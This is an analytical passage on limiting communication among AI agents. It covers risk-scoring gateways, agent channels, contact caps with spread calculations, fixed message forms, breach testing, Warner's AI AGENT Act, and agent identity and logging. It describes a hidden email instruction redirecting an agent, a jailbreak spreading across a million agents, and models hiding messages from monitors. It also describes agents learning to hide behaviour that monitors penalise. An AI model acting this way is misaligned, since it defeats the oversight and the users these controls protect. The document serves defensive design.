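where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is the sequence of steps it has taken so far, *s*\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of what all the organisation's agents have accessed. The result is a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the action would break the policy. For the information barrier it is 1 if the record shows that the agent has read data from one side and the proposed action involves the other side. Another policy returns 1 if a high-risk agent tries to send something outside the company before a person has approved it.

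Some policies return values between 0 and 1. One divides the sensitivity of the most confidential data the agent has touched by the highest level on the scale. If an agent has read a file rated 6 out of 10 and then tries to email a customer, this policy returns 0.6. A second policy, which limits how long a task may run, returns 0.2 because the agent has used 40 of its 200 permitted steps. The gateway combines the two as 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.2) = 0.68. The organisation decides in advance which scores allow the action, which require human approval and which end the task.

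The 0.68 is less precise than it looks. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent, and the 0.6 comes from a scale somebody chose, not from observed leaks. Kaptein and colleagues list calibration as an open problem. They expect the large majority of policies in practice to be yes-or-no policies, which avoid most of this difficulty.

The method seems to need little computation, since the gateway can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, whether a person has approved, and the number of steps, instead of rereading the whole history at each step. The same inputs always produce the same score, so an auditor can reproduce any decision. But the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors list the vendor Kyvvu as an affiliation. It offers a design for good practice, not a standard,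 and includes example policies inspired by the EU's AI Act.

Such a gateway works only if it can intercept actions before they happen and the agent cannot bypass it. The first condition cannot be met when an outside vendor runs the agent and supplies only logs. The second requires the deployer to block direct connections between agents too, because an agent that can write and run code may be able to contact another directly. A platform shared by several companies poses a further problem because the operator sees the messages but not what each sender read beforehand, unless the members agree to share that information.

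A gateway can also check where the contents of a message came from. Hayum and colleagues describe an agent that has to read Bob's email and reply to him. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the reply, with the user's calendar, to an attacker's address. Fixing the agent's steps in advance doesn't help, because the agent still has to take the address from the email. A system called CaMeL records the origin of every value and allows the message only if the address meets a rule, such as appearing in the user's approved contacts. This works well for addresses and sums of money, but a misleading sentence in a summary may not break any rule that software can check.

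For free text, Reid and colleagues suggest filtering out hidden content and having a quarantined agent, which cannot take actions, paraphrase outside material before other agents read it. These checks should run each time an agent reads the text. On Moltbook, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts to plant instructions within 72 hours. According to a separate disclosure, anyone could edit an existing post, so an attack could have been added after the post passed inspection.

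*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates three questions about a message: whether it came from the stated sender, whether enough qualified parties have endorsed it, and whether it is true. A gateway can answer the first two with signatures and rules, but it can rarely determine whether the message is true. The paper also cites G-Safeguard, which looks for attacks in the pattern of messages between agents and responds by changing the connections between them. With such a system, a deployer could start with fairly open communication and restrict it when trouble appears, but this works only if the attack is detected in time.

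### Separate channels for agent traffic

When agents and people use an online service through the same website, the operator can't shut out the agents without shutting out the people. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose agent channels, which separate agents' traffic from all other traffic to a service. If a harmful instruction starts to spread, the operator can close the agent channel while people keep using the service. Companies already isolate the systems that handle card payments in a similar way, and home routers can put visitors on a separate guest network.

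A service might separate agents by offering them their own software interface, or the internet's operators might reserve a block of addresses for them or route their traffic separately. The separate channel can then have its own rules, for example on undoing mistaken orders or handling sensitive data. An interface designed for agents also gives attackers fewer places to hide instructions than a web page does, although they could still plant text in it.

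The hard part is getting agents to use the channel. Chan and colleagues suggest making it more attractive than the human route, with higher rate limits, less delay and simpler navigation, while the service limits how fast anyone may act on the human route. They warned in 2025 that timing might matter. Agents then struggled with websites built for people, which gave them a reason to prefer something easier, but that reason weakens as they improve. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' agents have begun using services designed for humans, so it may already be getting harder to draw agents to a separate channel.

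An operator can also try to detect agents on the human route. CAPTCHAs and other tests that ask visitors to prove they are human tend to be unreliable. Speed is another clue. If a service limits what any visitor who clicks faster than a person could can access, it has in effect created an agent channel. An agent can avoid this by slowing down, but that limits how quickly it can do harm.

A separate channel therefore helps against fast attacks by agents that use it, but does little against an agent that passes for a person. Agents inside the channel can also influence one another until somebody closes it. Chan and colleagues address their idea mainly to researchers and developers, and it is neither a law nor a standard. The closest practical example is in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks see that an agent made the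 purchase. It labels agents' purchases without moving them to a separate channel, but a bank that can recognise these purchases has the information it needs to pause them.

### Caps on contacts and message rates

A cap limits how many other agents each agent may contact, or how many messages it may send in a given time. The agent framework, a gateway or the receiving service can count these and refuse any over the limit. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on each agent's rate of actions, tool use and total resource consumption, and compare them to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. For shared platforms, they describe graduated responses, from slowing agents down to pausing the whole system, and advise keeping the trigger levels secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below them. These measures are all good practice, but Reid and colleagues concede that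 the right thresholds are hard to determine.

Caps on message rates give people time to step in, which matters most when agents react to one another at machine speed. Caps on the number of contacts per agent reduce how many agents a harmful instruction can reach. Neither stops an agent from sending one harmful message, and an owner who registers a hundred agents can multiply any cap by a hundred unless the platform counts all of that owner's agents together.

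No one is in a position to impose a cap across the open internet. Reid and colleagues note that a failure can cross platforms with no common operator, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for triggering a halt that affected others.

### Which agents a cap has to reach

The number of new cases per case, which decides whether an instruction dies out, also shows where a cap on contacts has most effect. Let *T* be the chance that a harmful instruction passes along one link before somebody cleans the agent that carries it. If every agent has *k* links, a compromised agent received the instruction through one of them and can pass it on through the other *k* − 1. Each case then causes about

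*T*(*k* − 1)

new ones. With *T* = 0.2 and ten links, the figure is 1.8 and the spread grows. With four links it is 0.6 and the spread dies out.

Real networks are less even, because a dispatcher or a popular service may deal with hundreds of agents. Mark Newman's *Spread of epidemic disease on networks* (2002) supplies the general formula. The number of new cases per case is

*T* × (mean of *k*² − mean of *k*) / mean of *k*.

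Suppose 99% of agents have four links and 1% have 400. The mean of *k* is 7.96 and the mean of *k*² is 1,615.84, so the fraction is about 202. With *T* = 0.2, each case causes about 40 new ones, even though almost every agent has only four links, the number that looked safe before.

This is because the busiest agents have about half of all the links. An instruction that travels along a random link therefore reaches one of them about half the time, and from there it can continue along any of 399 other links.

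Different remedies have very different effects on this network:

| Change | New cases per case |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Cut the ordinary agents from four links to two | 53 |
| Cut the busiest 1% from 400 links to 30 | 0.97 |
| Cut the busiest 1% from 400 links to 20 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the average rises even though ordinary agents lose links, because the busiest agents keep theirs and so a larger share of the remaining links leads to them. A uniform cap of 30 would leave 99% of agents unaffected and still stop the growth. Without a cap, a filter would have to reduce *T* from 20% to below 0.5% to stop it, which would be very difficult given how often adaptive attackers have beaten published defences.

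The numbers are illustrative. The formula assumes that links connect agents at random, that *T* is the same on every link, and that the network is large enough that the instruction seldom reaches the same agent twice. In practice agents cluster in teams, which usually slows the spread because the same few agents keep exchanging messages with one another. The figure would be lower if busy agents were better protected than the rest, and higher if they processed more outside text with less scrutiny.

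The calculation also treats links as fixed. In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, cited by Hayum and colleagues, each agent talked to only one other at a time. The researchers placed a jailbreak, an input that overrides a model's safety training, in one agent's memory and paired the agents at random in each round. After 27 to 31 rounds, the jailbreak had reached every agent in a network of a million. It would have taken 20 rounds if the number of compromised agents had doubled each time, so the limit of one conversation at a time hardly slowed the spread. Hayum and colleagues point out that real deployments are less uniform, but a cap should still count how many different agents each one contacts in the time it would take to find and clean a compromised agent. If that takes a week, a cap of 30 contacts a day could allow an agent to reach 210 different agents.

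### A required form for messages

Agents can be free to contact one another but required to write their messages in a fixed form. The sender fills in named fields, and software rejects any message that doesn't fit. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request in free text, accurately but without the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the departure airport field would be empty, so the booking agent would stop and ask.

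They rate such structured handoffs among the most useful technical investments a deployer can make, and they cite a study in which about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. Structured handoffs are also good practice, but the operator of a shared platform can enforce the form for everyone by making it a condition of entry.

A form also leaves less room for harmful instructions. A field that accepts only a date can't hold an order to forward the message, but a "comments" field can, so a form protects only as well as its least restrictive field. Agents can also still send secret signals through a form. If two agents share a code, a quantity between 1 and 1,000 can carry almost ten bits of hidden information, which is enough to coordinate on a price.

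Hidden signals are harder to catch in ordinary language. Hayum and colleagues cite work by Motwani and colleagues in which language models exchanged hidden messages in normal-looking text while equally capable models monitored the exchange. More powerful models did this better. A layer that paraphrases each message before delivery can block many such signals, but not all.

Some deployers may require only that a person can read the messages. This leaves agents more freedom than a form does, and it helps people check what happened more than it prevents problems. Reid and colleagues expect agents' communication to drift towards compact formats that humans can't interpret without special tools, simply because these are more efficient. A deployer can require a readable explanation alongside each message, though the explanation may not match what the agents act on. Developers should also keep the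 results of monitoring these messages out of training, because an agent that loses reward whenever a monitor objects may learn to hide what the monitor objects to.

### Closing or licensing agent-only platforms

In the spread calculation, a forum like Moltbook acts as a very busy agent, because anyone who posts there can reach every agent that reads it. Closing the forum would remove all those links at once, along with any instruction file the platform distributes to its members. A deployer can get the same protection for its own agents by blocking the site.

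The effect on the wider population would probably be smaller, since agents can meet elsewhere. Reid and colleagues report that when agents in the AI Village were given the task of interacting with outside agents, they built a public contact page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and listed themselves in registries where other agents could find them. A law against agent-only forums would not cover GitHub, and closing GitHub would stop a large amount of human work.

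No government appears to have proposed closing or licensing such forums. The closest proposal is S. 5051, a US Senate bill that seems to be the introduced version of Warner's draft. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Federal Trade Commission would set rules on agents' access in particular sectors and requirements for bodies that issue certificates. A certificate from a recognised body would create a presumption of compliance, which an opponent could rebut with evidence. The national standards institute, NIST, would identify or develop open protocols for verifying an agent's identity and its authority to act. This would be a form of licensing for agents that use other companies' services, but it would not cover a forum where agents only talk.

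Existing law may discourage some conduct on these forums without closing them. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, argues that competition law could hold people responsible if they fail to put safeguards in place and their agents breach competition rules on a forum such as Moltbook. The firm calls this step novel but fairly consistent with existing cases. Such liability would give deployers a reason to limit their own agents, which is probably more practical than shutting a site whose members can move elsewhere.

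Hayum and colleagues instead recommend that CAISI partner with platforms such as OpenClaw to study how agents behave in real use. That seems sensible while the harm from agent-only forums is uncertain, because closing them would also remove one of the few places where researchers can watch large numbers of agents interact.

### From the failure to the limit

A limit is easier to choose after identifying the tier, the failure and the most connected agents, in that order. Suppose the factory now runs 40 agents. A dispatcher sends work to the other 39, each of which also exchanges messages with two others in that group. One of the 39, the purchasing agent, also trades with suppliers on the shared platform.

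The factory starts with the tier because the tier determines which limits are available. The factory governs all the links between its own 40 agents and can change them without asking anyone. Its links to suppliers fall under the platform's rules, so it can restrict only its own side of them. It should treat the internal links and the supplier links as separate problems, since the suppliers would have to accept any limit designed for the whole system.

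The company then identifies the failure it wants to prevent. This might be a harmful instruction in a supplier's message that spreads through the company, or suppliers' agents keeping prices high by watching one another. No limit on the company's own agents' messages will help with the second problem, so it should look at prices instead.

Next it counts the links between agents, including shared files and mailboxes, preferably from logs rather than the design. The dispatcher has 39 links and every other agent has three. With *T* = 0.2, the formula gives 2.2 new cases per case, so an instruction could spread. The figure is rough because the network is small and has only one dispatcher to compromise, but it shows where to act.

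The factory chooses the limit only after that, and it's usually best to start with the loosest one that deals with the busiest agent. The factory can't cap the dispatcher at a handful of contacts, because the dispatcher's job is to send out work, but it can require a fixed form without free text on those 39 links. If no instruction can pass through the form, only the links between colleagues still matter, and the figure falls to 0.2. If the dispatcher must pass on free text, the factory needs a gateway on those links, with a rule that a human must approve any task based on a supplier's message before it leads to a payment.

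The purchasing agent needs a stricter limit because it receives text from outside the factory. The factory can limit its outside contacts to the approved suppliers, give it no access to the other agents' shared files, and let it report to the dispatcher only through the form. If a supplier's agent sends a harmful instruction, the purchasing agent may still obey it, but within the factory it can send free text only to the two agents it works with, not to the dispatcher. The factory can also cut those two links if the agents' work allows it.

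## Testing a communication limit and counting its costs

The factory's dispatcher now accepts only a fixed form, and its purchasing agent has no access to the other agents' shared files. The factory has to test these limits in practice, because a diagram of them wouldn't show a comments field that someone forgot to remove from the form. It also has to track the problems the limits cause. If orders start to arrive late, the staff will look for ways around the form, and it will no longer protect anyone.

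### Defining a breach and setting up a fair test

The factory needs a definition of a breach that two testers would apply in the same way, because a tester who just looks for "harmful messages" will judge harm differently from day to day. For example, a breach could be any run in which text from a supplier leads an agent other than the purchasing agent to act without a person's approval. A run is one order, from the instruction to the stored outcome. The factory should fix this unit before testing because it changes the rate. Three breaches in 300 orders is a rate of 1% per order, but only 0.1% per message if each order involves ten messages.

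It also helps to count crossings, which are runs in which a supplier's text reached another agent, whether or not that agent acted on it. Crossings happen more often than breaches, so a small test is more likely to reveal them. They also show how much the factory relies on its models to ignore bad instructions. Any shared resource can carry unintended messages, so no list of forbidden channels is complete. Both counts should therefore depend on where the text ended up, regardless of its route.

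The testers should run the same attacks with the limit switched off. If a planted instruction fails even then, the attack was too weak, and its failure with the limit switched on doesn't show that the limit works.

The test should also resemble a busy day. A gateway that easily checks ten messages a minute may build up a queue at a thousand. Its developers will have decided, perhaps without much thought, whether a message passes unchecked when the check takes too long. People who approve payments also read less carefully when forty requests are waiting. So the factory should test at its peak number of simultaneous runs, with the models it normally uses, a copy of memory filled over weeks of work, and approvers with their usual workload. At least some testers should know how the form works and try to get past it, as a real attacker would.

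### What zero breaches in 300 runs can show

Suppose the factory runs 300 independent trials and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is *p*, the chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%.

For any reasonably large number of clean trials *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 trials, the bound is about 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, at least 19 out of 20 such tests would have produced a breach.

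After 300 test runs without a breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At the factory's 10,000 runs a day, that would mean up to 100 breaches a day.

| Independent runs without a breach | 95% upper bound | Breaches a day still possible at 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But a vendor who reports "no breaches in testing" without the number of trials tells the buyer very little. A low rate reported without a bound is similarly uninformative. One breach in 300 trials is a rate of 0.33%, but the upper bound is about 1.6%.

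The multiplication also assumes that the test runs resemble ordinary ones. If every test run contained a planted attack, but only one real run in a hundred meets an attack, the clean test is consistent with about one breach a day instead of 100. The lower figure depends on a guess about how often attacks occur, and that guess will be too low if somebody decides to target the factory.

### Why trials of connected agents are not independent

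The 3/*n* rule requires that the outcome of one trial does not affect another, and this condition fails in a multi-agent system. Suppose the 300 runs share a memory. In the first run, an agent notices the planted instruction and stores a warning about the supplier. The agents in the other 299 runs read the warning and stay safe. The test records no successful attacks, but it has only tested once whether an agent notices the instruction. The test can also overstate the risk, when one successful attack stores a bad entry that every later run reads.

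Survey statisticians have a standard correction for grouped data, which gives a rough idea of the damage. If the runs fall into groups of *m*, the number of independent trials they are worth is about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (every run in a group ends the same way). Take 300 clean runs in ten groups of 30. With *ρ* at 0.1, they are worth about 77 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to almost 4%. With *ρ* at 1 they are worth ten, and the bound is about 26%.

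A test with no breaches gives no way to estimate *ρ*, since all the outcomes are the same. The cautious choice is to treat each group as a single trial and reset memory, storage and accounts between groups. To reach the 1% bound, the factory then needs 300 groups, or 9,000 runs if each group has 30. The bound now applies to the share of groups in which anything went wrong, rather than the share of runs. Counted this way, the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 were closer to one trial than to 1,200.

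An average can also hide the worst case. An average of a hundred breaches a day could mean a hundred separate mistakes every day or one outbreak a week involving 700 agents. The separate mistakes are a nuisance that a company can budget for, but the outbreak looks more like the attack on Hugging Face. A test report should therefore give the size of the largest outbreak alongside the rate.

### What a limit does to ordinary work

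False alarms are usually the first problem to appear. Suppose ten of the factory's 10,000 daily runs contain a real attack. The gateway stops nine of them, but it also stops 2% of the ordinary runs, which is about 200. Someone must then review 209 stopped runs a day to find nine attacks. At three minutes each, this takes more than ten hours, and a reviewer who has just cleared fifty harmless orders will probably approve the next one without checking it carefully. The factory could make the gateway less sensitive, but it may then miss more attacks, so neither the breach rate nor the false-alarm rate means much without the other.

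A limit can also prevent deals that agents would otherwise have made. Harvard Business Review describes a controlled simulation in which AI agents represented companies that might do business with each other. The researchers varied how much commercially relevant information the companies disclosed, how much the agents could decide for themselves, whether the other side could see an agent's reputation, and how rigidly a protocol structured the exchange.

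Of the four, only disclosure helped consistently. More autonomy helped mainly at the later stage, when agents had to move from assessing an offer to committing to it. Visible reputation made agents more likely to engage with a counterparty and propose an exploratory meeting. With the structured protocol, fewer exchanges progressed through the early and middle stages.

This weakens the case for fixed forms, but less than it seems to. The article gives no effect sizes and does not report that the protocol reduced the number of final deals. A protocol that ended hopeless exchanges early would also reduce progress at those stages, and that would not be a loss. How well fixed forms work also depends on the setting. When a chatbot hands a trip to a booking agent in the same company, the designer knows which fields the booking needs. Two companies that have never traded don't yet know what they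 need to tell each other, and a form written in advance may have no field for the detail that would have made the deal. It seems reasonable to keep forms for routine handoffs and allow freer conversation in first contacts, with a person or a gateway between the conversation and any payment.

Disclosure can coexist with the seemingly opposite remedy of publishing less about rivals' prices so that sellers can't collude, as long as the information goes to different people. For example, a supplier can tell the factory its costs and delivery times without telling other suppliers.

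Even between trading partners, more information may not always help. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), which opens with about seventy people who let Claude agents bargain for them, explains why. A person deciding alone can't lose from extra information, because she can ignore it, but in a bargain the other side reacts to what it learns. If the supplier's agent finds out that the factory will run out of filters on Friday, it can offer faster delivery, which benefits both, or raise the price. Existing theory does not settle how language-model agents will respond, so the paper treats the balance between these two effects as a question for experiments.

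A deployer can run a small version of such an experiment. *LLM-X* (2026), a design for an exchange where people's personal agents negotiate, shows what one could vary. One agent issues a call for proposals, others reply with offers, and the first accepts or rejects them. Gateways check each agent's identity, the format of its messages and how many it sends. *LLM-X* claims that operators can trade robustness against fairness and efficiency by adjusting the policies for accepting offers. The factory could give its agents the same orders under a strict setting and a loose one, changing one limit at a time, and compare the breaches, the orders completed, the prices paid and the hours of human review.

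A test of a communication limit should also identify who bears each cost. The colluding firms in the simulated market would call their lost profit a cost of enforcement, but enforcement was partly meant to reduce that profit.

### Safety as a reason to exclude rivals

A company that limits its own agents bears the cost, but a large platform that shuts out other companies' agents may profit, because its customers then have to use the platform's own agent or shop for themselves and see the advertisements. The platform can cite safety as its reason, and that may be true.

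Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how hard it is to tell whether a restriction on agents is meant to protect security or commercial interests. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued, arguing that the agent accessed accounts covertly and posed security risks, as The Indian Express reported in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Perplexity replied that Amazon's real objection was that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Any service that wants to know when it is dealing with an agent could fairly make that complaint.

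A federal judge barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The court said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The ruling largely concerned a computer-hacking law. The judges held that Perplexity's users were the ones who accessed Amazon's computers, so Perplexity itself probably had not broken that law. They did not decide whether Amazon's security concerns were sincere. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but the lawsuit continues.

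Some further evidence suggests a commercial motive. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) relays a report by The Information that some technology companies object to outside agents because fewer human visitors would mean less advertising revenue. According to the same report, Amazon changed its code to keep competing agents out, although its chief executive had said he was open to letting them in.

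### Warner's bill on access for outside agents

Senator Mark Warner's draft bill tries to separate genuine security limits from those that serve a platform's own interests. His office argues in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) that, without the bill, dominant platforms could restrict competing agents or steer users towards their own products. The office's draft text, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers consumer platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Users could appoint an outside agent to shop, post or change settings for them, and the platform would have to provide an interface for that agent on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms.

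The platform could still impose limits. The draft requires it to set privacy and security standards for agents, but only as far as reasonably necessary to address a threat to the platform or its users' data. The platform would file these standards with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would publish them. Any usage caps would have to be reasonably proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access.

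If an agent fails the security standards, the platform could refuse it at once. It would then have to explain the refusal to the agent's provider and report it to the FTC. The provider would get time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days in the draft), and the platform could keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider could also appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's own evidence did not support it. This order suits security because the platform can block an agent before any dispute is resolved.

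The draft also contains a communication limit. An agent could not hand its authority to another company's agent without the user's express and specific permission, which the user could withdraw. The second agent would owe the user the same duties as the first.

Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 21 July 2026, the same day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and has not become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it among Warner's proposals on 18 November, after midterm elections that gave his party majorities in both chambers. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Warner will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*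 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the direction of AI policy under the new majorities as still unclear.

The bill has problems even for those who share its aim. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it would give agents a separate "door", where the platform can set special rules and revoke access, but does not address agents that operate the user's own browser. Comet works this way, so the case that made the issue famous might fall outside the bill. The firm also leaves open how much compulsory access would increase opportunities for attackers. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) doubts that the bill's prerequisites exist yet, since even a willing provider may be unable to keep an agent faithful to its user. She adds that the EU has found similar duties hard to enforce against Meta and Apple.

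Published test results would help, whatever happens to the bill. A platform that excludes outside agents for safety should be able to state what it counts as a breach, how often outside agents cause one, and how its own agent does on the same test. If its own agent does no better and keeps its access, the safety argument looks weak. If outside agents do much worse, their providers know what to fix.

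### Blanket bans in contracts

A company can also restrict agents by contract, and here the temptation is to ban everything. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that many large corporate buyers now forbid their suppliers to use agentic AI at all, in a clause that has become almost standard. It makes the case against such clauses in a commentary on a paper about agents that four UK regulators published in March 2026. (The regulators' paper doesn't discuss contracts, so the argument is the firm's own.)

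The objection is that a blanket ban treats every agent as the same threat. A supplier might use an agent inside its own systems to schedule work, send invoices or reorder stock, and the ban would cover that agent even though it never touches the buyer's data. To show what the buyer gives up, Lewis Silkin cites a study from the regulators' paper in which an AI assistant for customer support increased the number of issues resolved per hour by about 15%.

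That figure is a poor measure of the benefits lost under the limit. It comes from one assistant in one kind of work, so it is weak evidence of what suppliers would gain from agents that reorder stock. The firm also considers only the risk to the buyer's information. If the filter supplier's stock agent orders the wrong material, the factory won't get its filters, even though its data are safe.

A ban is easy to write, and a buyer that can't inspect a supplier's agents may have no better way to judge them. But the buyer usually can't check whether the supplier obeys the ban either, so it may mostly discourage honest suppliers from mentioning their agents. The factory would probably learn more from a narrower clause. It could require approval for any agent that reads its data, makes commitments to it or exchanges free text with its agents, ask to be told about the others, and settle who pays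 when an agent makes a mistake.

### Narrow, temporary and proportionate limits

Defenders of limits can answer most of these objections by noting that a limit need not be broad or permanent. The factory bans free text only on the dispatcher's links, and the ban ends on a set date unless somebody renews it based on the evidence. The factory asks for human approval only for orders above a certain sum, so small orders go through without delay. Warner's draft applies a similar idea to platforms by tying limits to a threat and making the platform explain each refusal.

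The Harvard Business Review article on the business-to-business simulation also recommends starting small, even though the strict protocol in the simulation did badly. It suggests pilots in tasks such as finding or shortlisting suppliers, where a company can contain the risk. The agents would have narrow permissions and explicit decision rules, and people would review their work before it affected a real commitment. The company could then loosen the limits as the agents complete more runs without problems.

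A pilot with 100 independent runs a day reaches 300 runs in three days, which supports an upper bound of 1% on the breach rate if none of them contains a breach. Supporting a bound of 0.01% takes 30,000 clean runs, or 300 days. Long before then, the developer will probably have updated the model, or somebody will have changed a tool or an instruction file, and the earlier runs will be weaker evidence about the system in use. After a large change, the count should start again. Most deployers will therefore never be able to show by testing alone that breaches are as rare as they would like.

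They can still reduce what each breach costs. Suppose each run can make one payment, and the agent may spend up to $5,000 without approval. A hundred breaches a day could then cost $500,000. If the factory lowers the ceiling to $50 for the first months, the same number of breaches would cost at most $5,000, though people would have to approve many more orders. The factory can't cap the harm from a leaked customer file this way, so runs that handle personal data should stay under the stricter limit for longer.

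## Identifying agents and keeping records of what they exchange

Several of these limits depend on knowing whose agent is at the other end. The factory's list of approved suppliers is useless if an impostor can send messages in a supplier's name. A platform can't apply a single cap to all of one owner's agents unless it can tell that they share an owner. An agent ID, which links a running agent to its deployer, would supply that information.

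Identification can also replace some blocking. A shop that serves the public can accept agents it has never dealt with if it can find their owners when something goes wrong. In the market experiment, deterrence requires that the chance of a penalty times its size at least equal the gain from cheating, so better tracing lowers the penalty needed. If cheating the shop brings in $1,000, the penalty must be at least $20,000 when the shop can trace one cheat in twenty, but only $1,250 when it can trace four in five.

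This works for harm that somebody can reverse or pay for afterwards, such as a mistaken order. The shop still needs barriers against leaks of customer files, which nobody can undo, and against harmful instructions, which can pass through many genuine agents before anyone reads a log.

### The model, the instance and the responsible person

Chan and colleagues use the word "instance" for a model and its surrounding software as set up for one user, with its own history, tools and memory. The factory's 40 agents are 40 instances, but they may all run on the same model, which thousands of other companies also use. If the model itself has a flaw, the model's name matters because the developer has to warn every customer. If someone has planted a false entry in one agent's memory, the factory has to know which agent. A supplier seeking compensation needs the name of a company or a person.

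Several parties may share responsibility for an agent. Chan and colleagues mention the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and the corporation that employs them both. They use "identity binding" to mean checking a legal identity and linking it to an agent. A separate process, certification, supports claims about an agent instance, such as which tools it can reach or how much autonomy its owner has given it. In their scheme, the agent ID holds this information.

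A signed A2A card covers only part of this, because the supplier may run hundreds of instances behind the same card.

### An agent ID from issue to revocation

No widely used system performs all the steps below for agents from different companies, but most of the necessary components exist. Suppose the factory wants an ID for its purchasing agent.

1. The factory's identity software *issues* an identifier and a pair of keys. The harness keeps the private key out of the model's reach, so that no email can trick the model into revealing it. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes binding the ID to claims that others can verify, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model. If somebody swaps the model, the claim no longer matches.
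2. A registry *links* the identifier to the deployer. It checks the factory's legal identity, much as a bank does with a new customer, and stores the result.
3. At *first contact*, the supplier's software sends a random number. The harness signs it with the private key, and the supplier checks the signature with the matching public key. An eavesdropper can't reuse the answer because the next number will be different.
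4. The factory *delegates* narrow authority through a signed token, a small file that permits the agent to buy filters from this supplier, for up to $5,000, until six o'clock. If the agent asks another agent to arrange delivery, it passes on a smaller permission, perhaps for one delivery costing up to $200. The software at the receiving end refuses anything beyond the token.
5. The token *expires*, and the agent has to request a new one.
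6. If the factory discovers that someone has tampered with the agent, it *revokes* the ID, and the supplier's next check fails.

Many deployers use much cruder methods. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on the standards institute's cybersecurity blog, describes people who share their own passwords with agents or give them long-lived keys. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and deployers often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. When an agent uses an employee's account, nobody can tell from the records whether the employee or the agent acted.

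The sooner a credential expires, the less damage a thief can do with it. At the factory's 10,000 runs a day, spread evenly, a stolen credential that lasts 24 hours could cover 10,000 runs, and one that lasts 15 minutes about 104. But shorter lifetimes make the factory more dependent on the server that issues new credentials. If that server fails, agents with 15-minute credentials stop trading within 15 minutes, unless suppliers accept expired credentials, which would let a thief keep using stolen ones.

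Delegation is less mature. Traditional access tokens carry only coarse permissions, such as the use of a whole purchasing system. According to NIST, a newer specification called Rich Authorization Requests allows finer permissions, and another, Transaction Tokens, aims to pass permissions along a chain of people and agents and narrow them at each step. Neither checks whether an order is sensible, so if a hostile message persuades an agent to buy $4,900 worth of the wrong filters, the agent is still acting within its token's permissions.

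### What a record of an exchange should contain

An ID establishes who took part, and a record is needed to establish what happened. A useful entry for one message would have these fields:

| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Purchasing agent, instance 17, factory | Whose agent acted, and which one |
| Recipient | Sales agent, instance 203, supplier | Who else may be affected |
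| Time | 10:02:14, message 6 of the exchange | The order of events |
| Authority | Token for filters, up to $5,000 | Whether the agent had permission |
| Content or its hash | "400 filters at $12" | What the agents agreed |
| Resulting action | Payment of $4,800 | What the message led to |

It also helps to store with each message a reference to the one that prompted it, because an investigator can then follow the chain backwards without guessing.

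A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and changing even one character of the text produces a different code. A company that stores only hashes can later confirm that a text somebody else supplies is the original, but it can't recover a text that everyone has deleted. Hashes also protect short messages poorly. If the message is a quantity between 1 and 1,000, a snooper can calculate all 1,000 hashes and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this.

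Each company should keep its own log in a place its agents can't write to. The receiving side's log is especially valuable because the sender's agent doesn't write it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, makes this point and advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim to check. It adds that when a vendor runs the agent, the vendor holds the record of its steps, while the customer holds the logs of the systems it touched.

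A company might also alter its own log. Each entry can include the hash of the previous entry, so that changing one entry breaks every later link and makes the alteration visible. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals.

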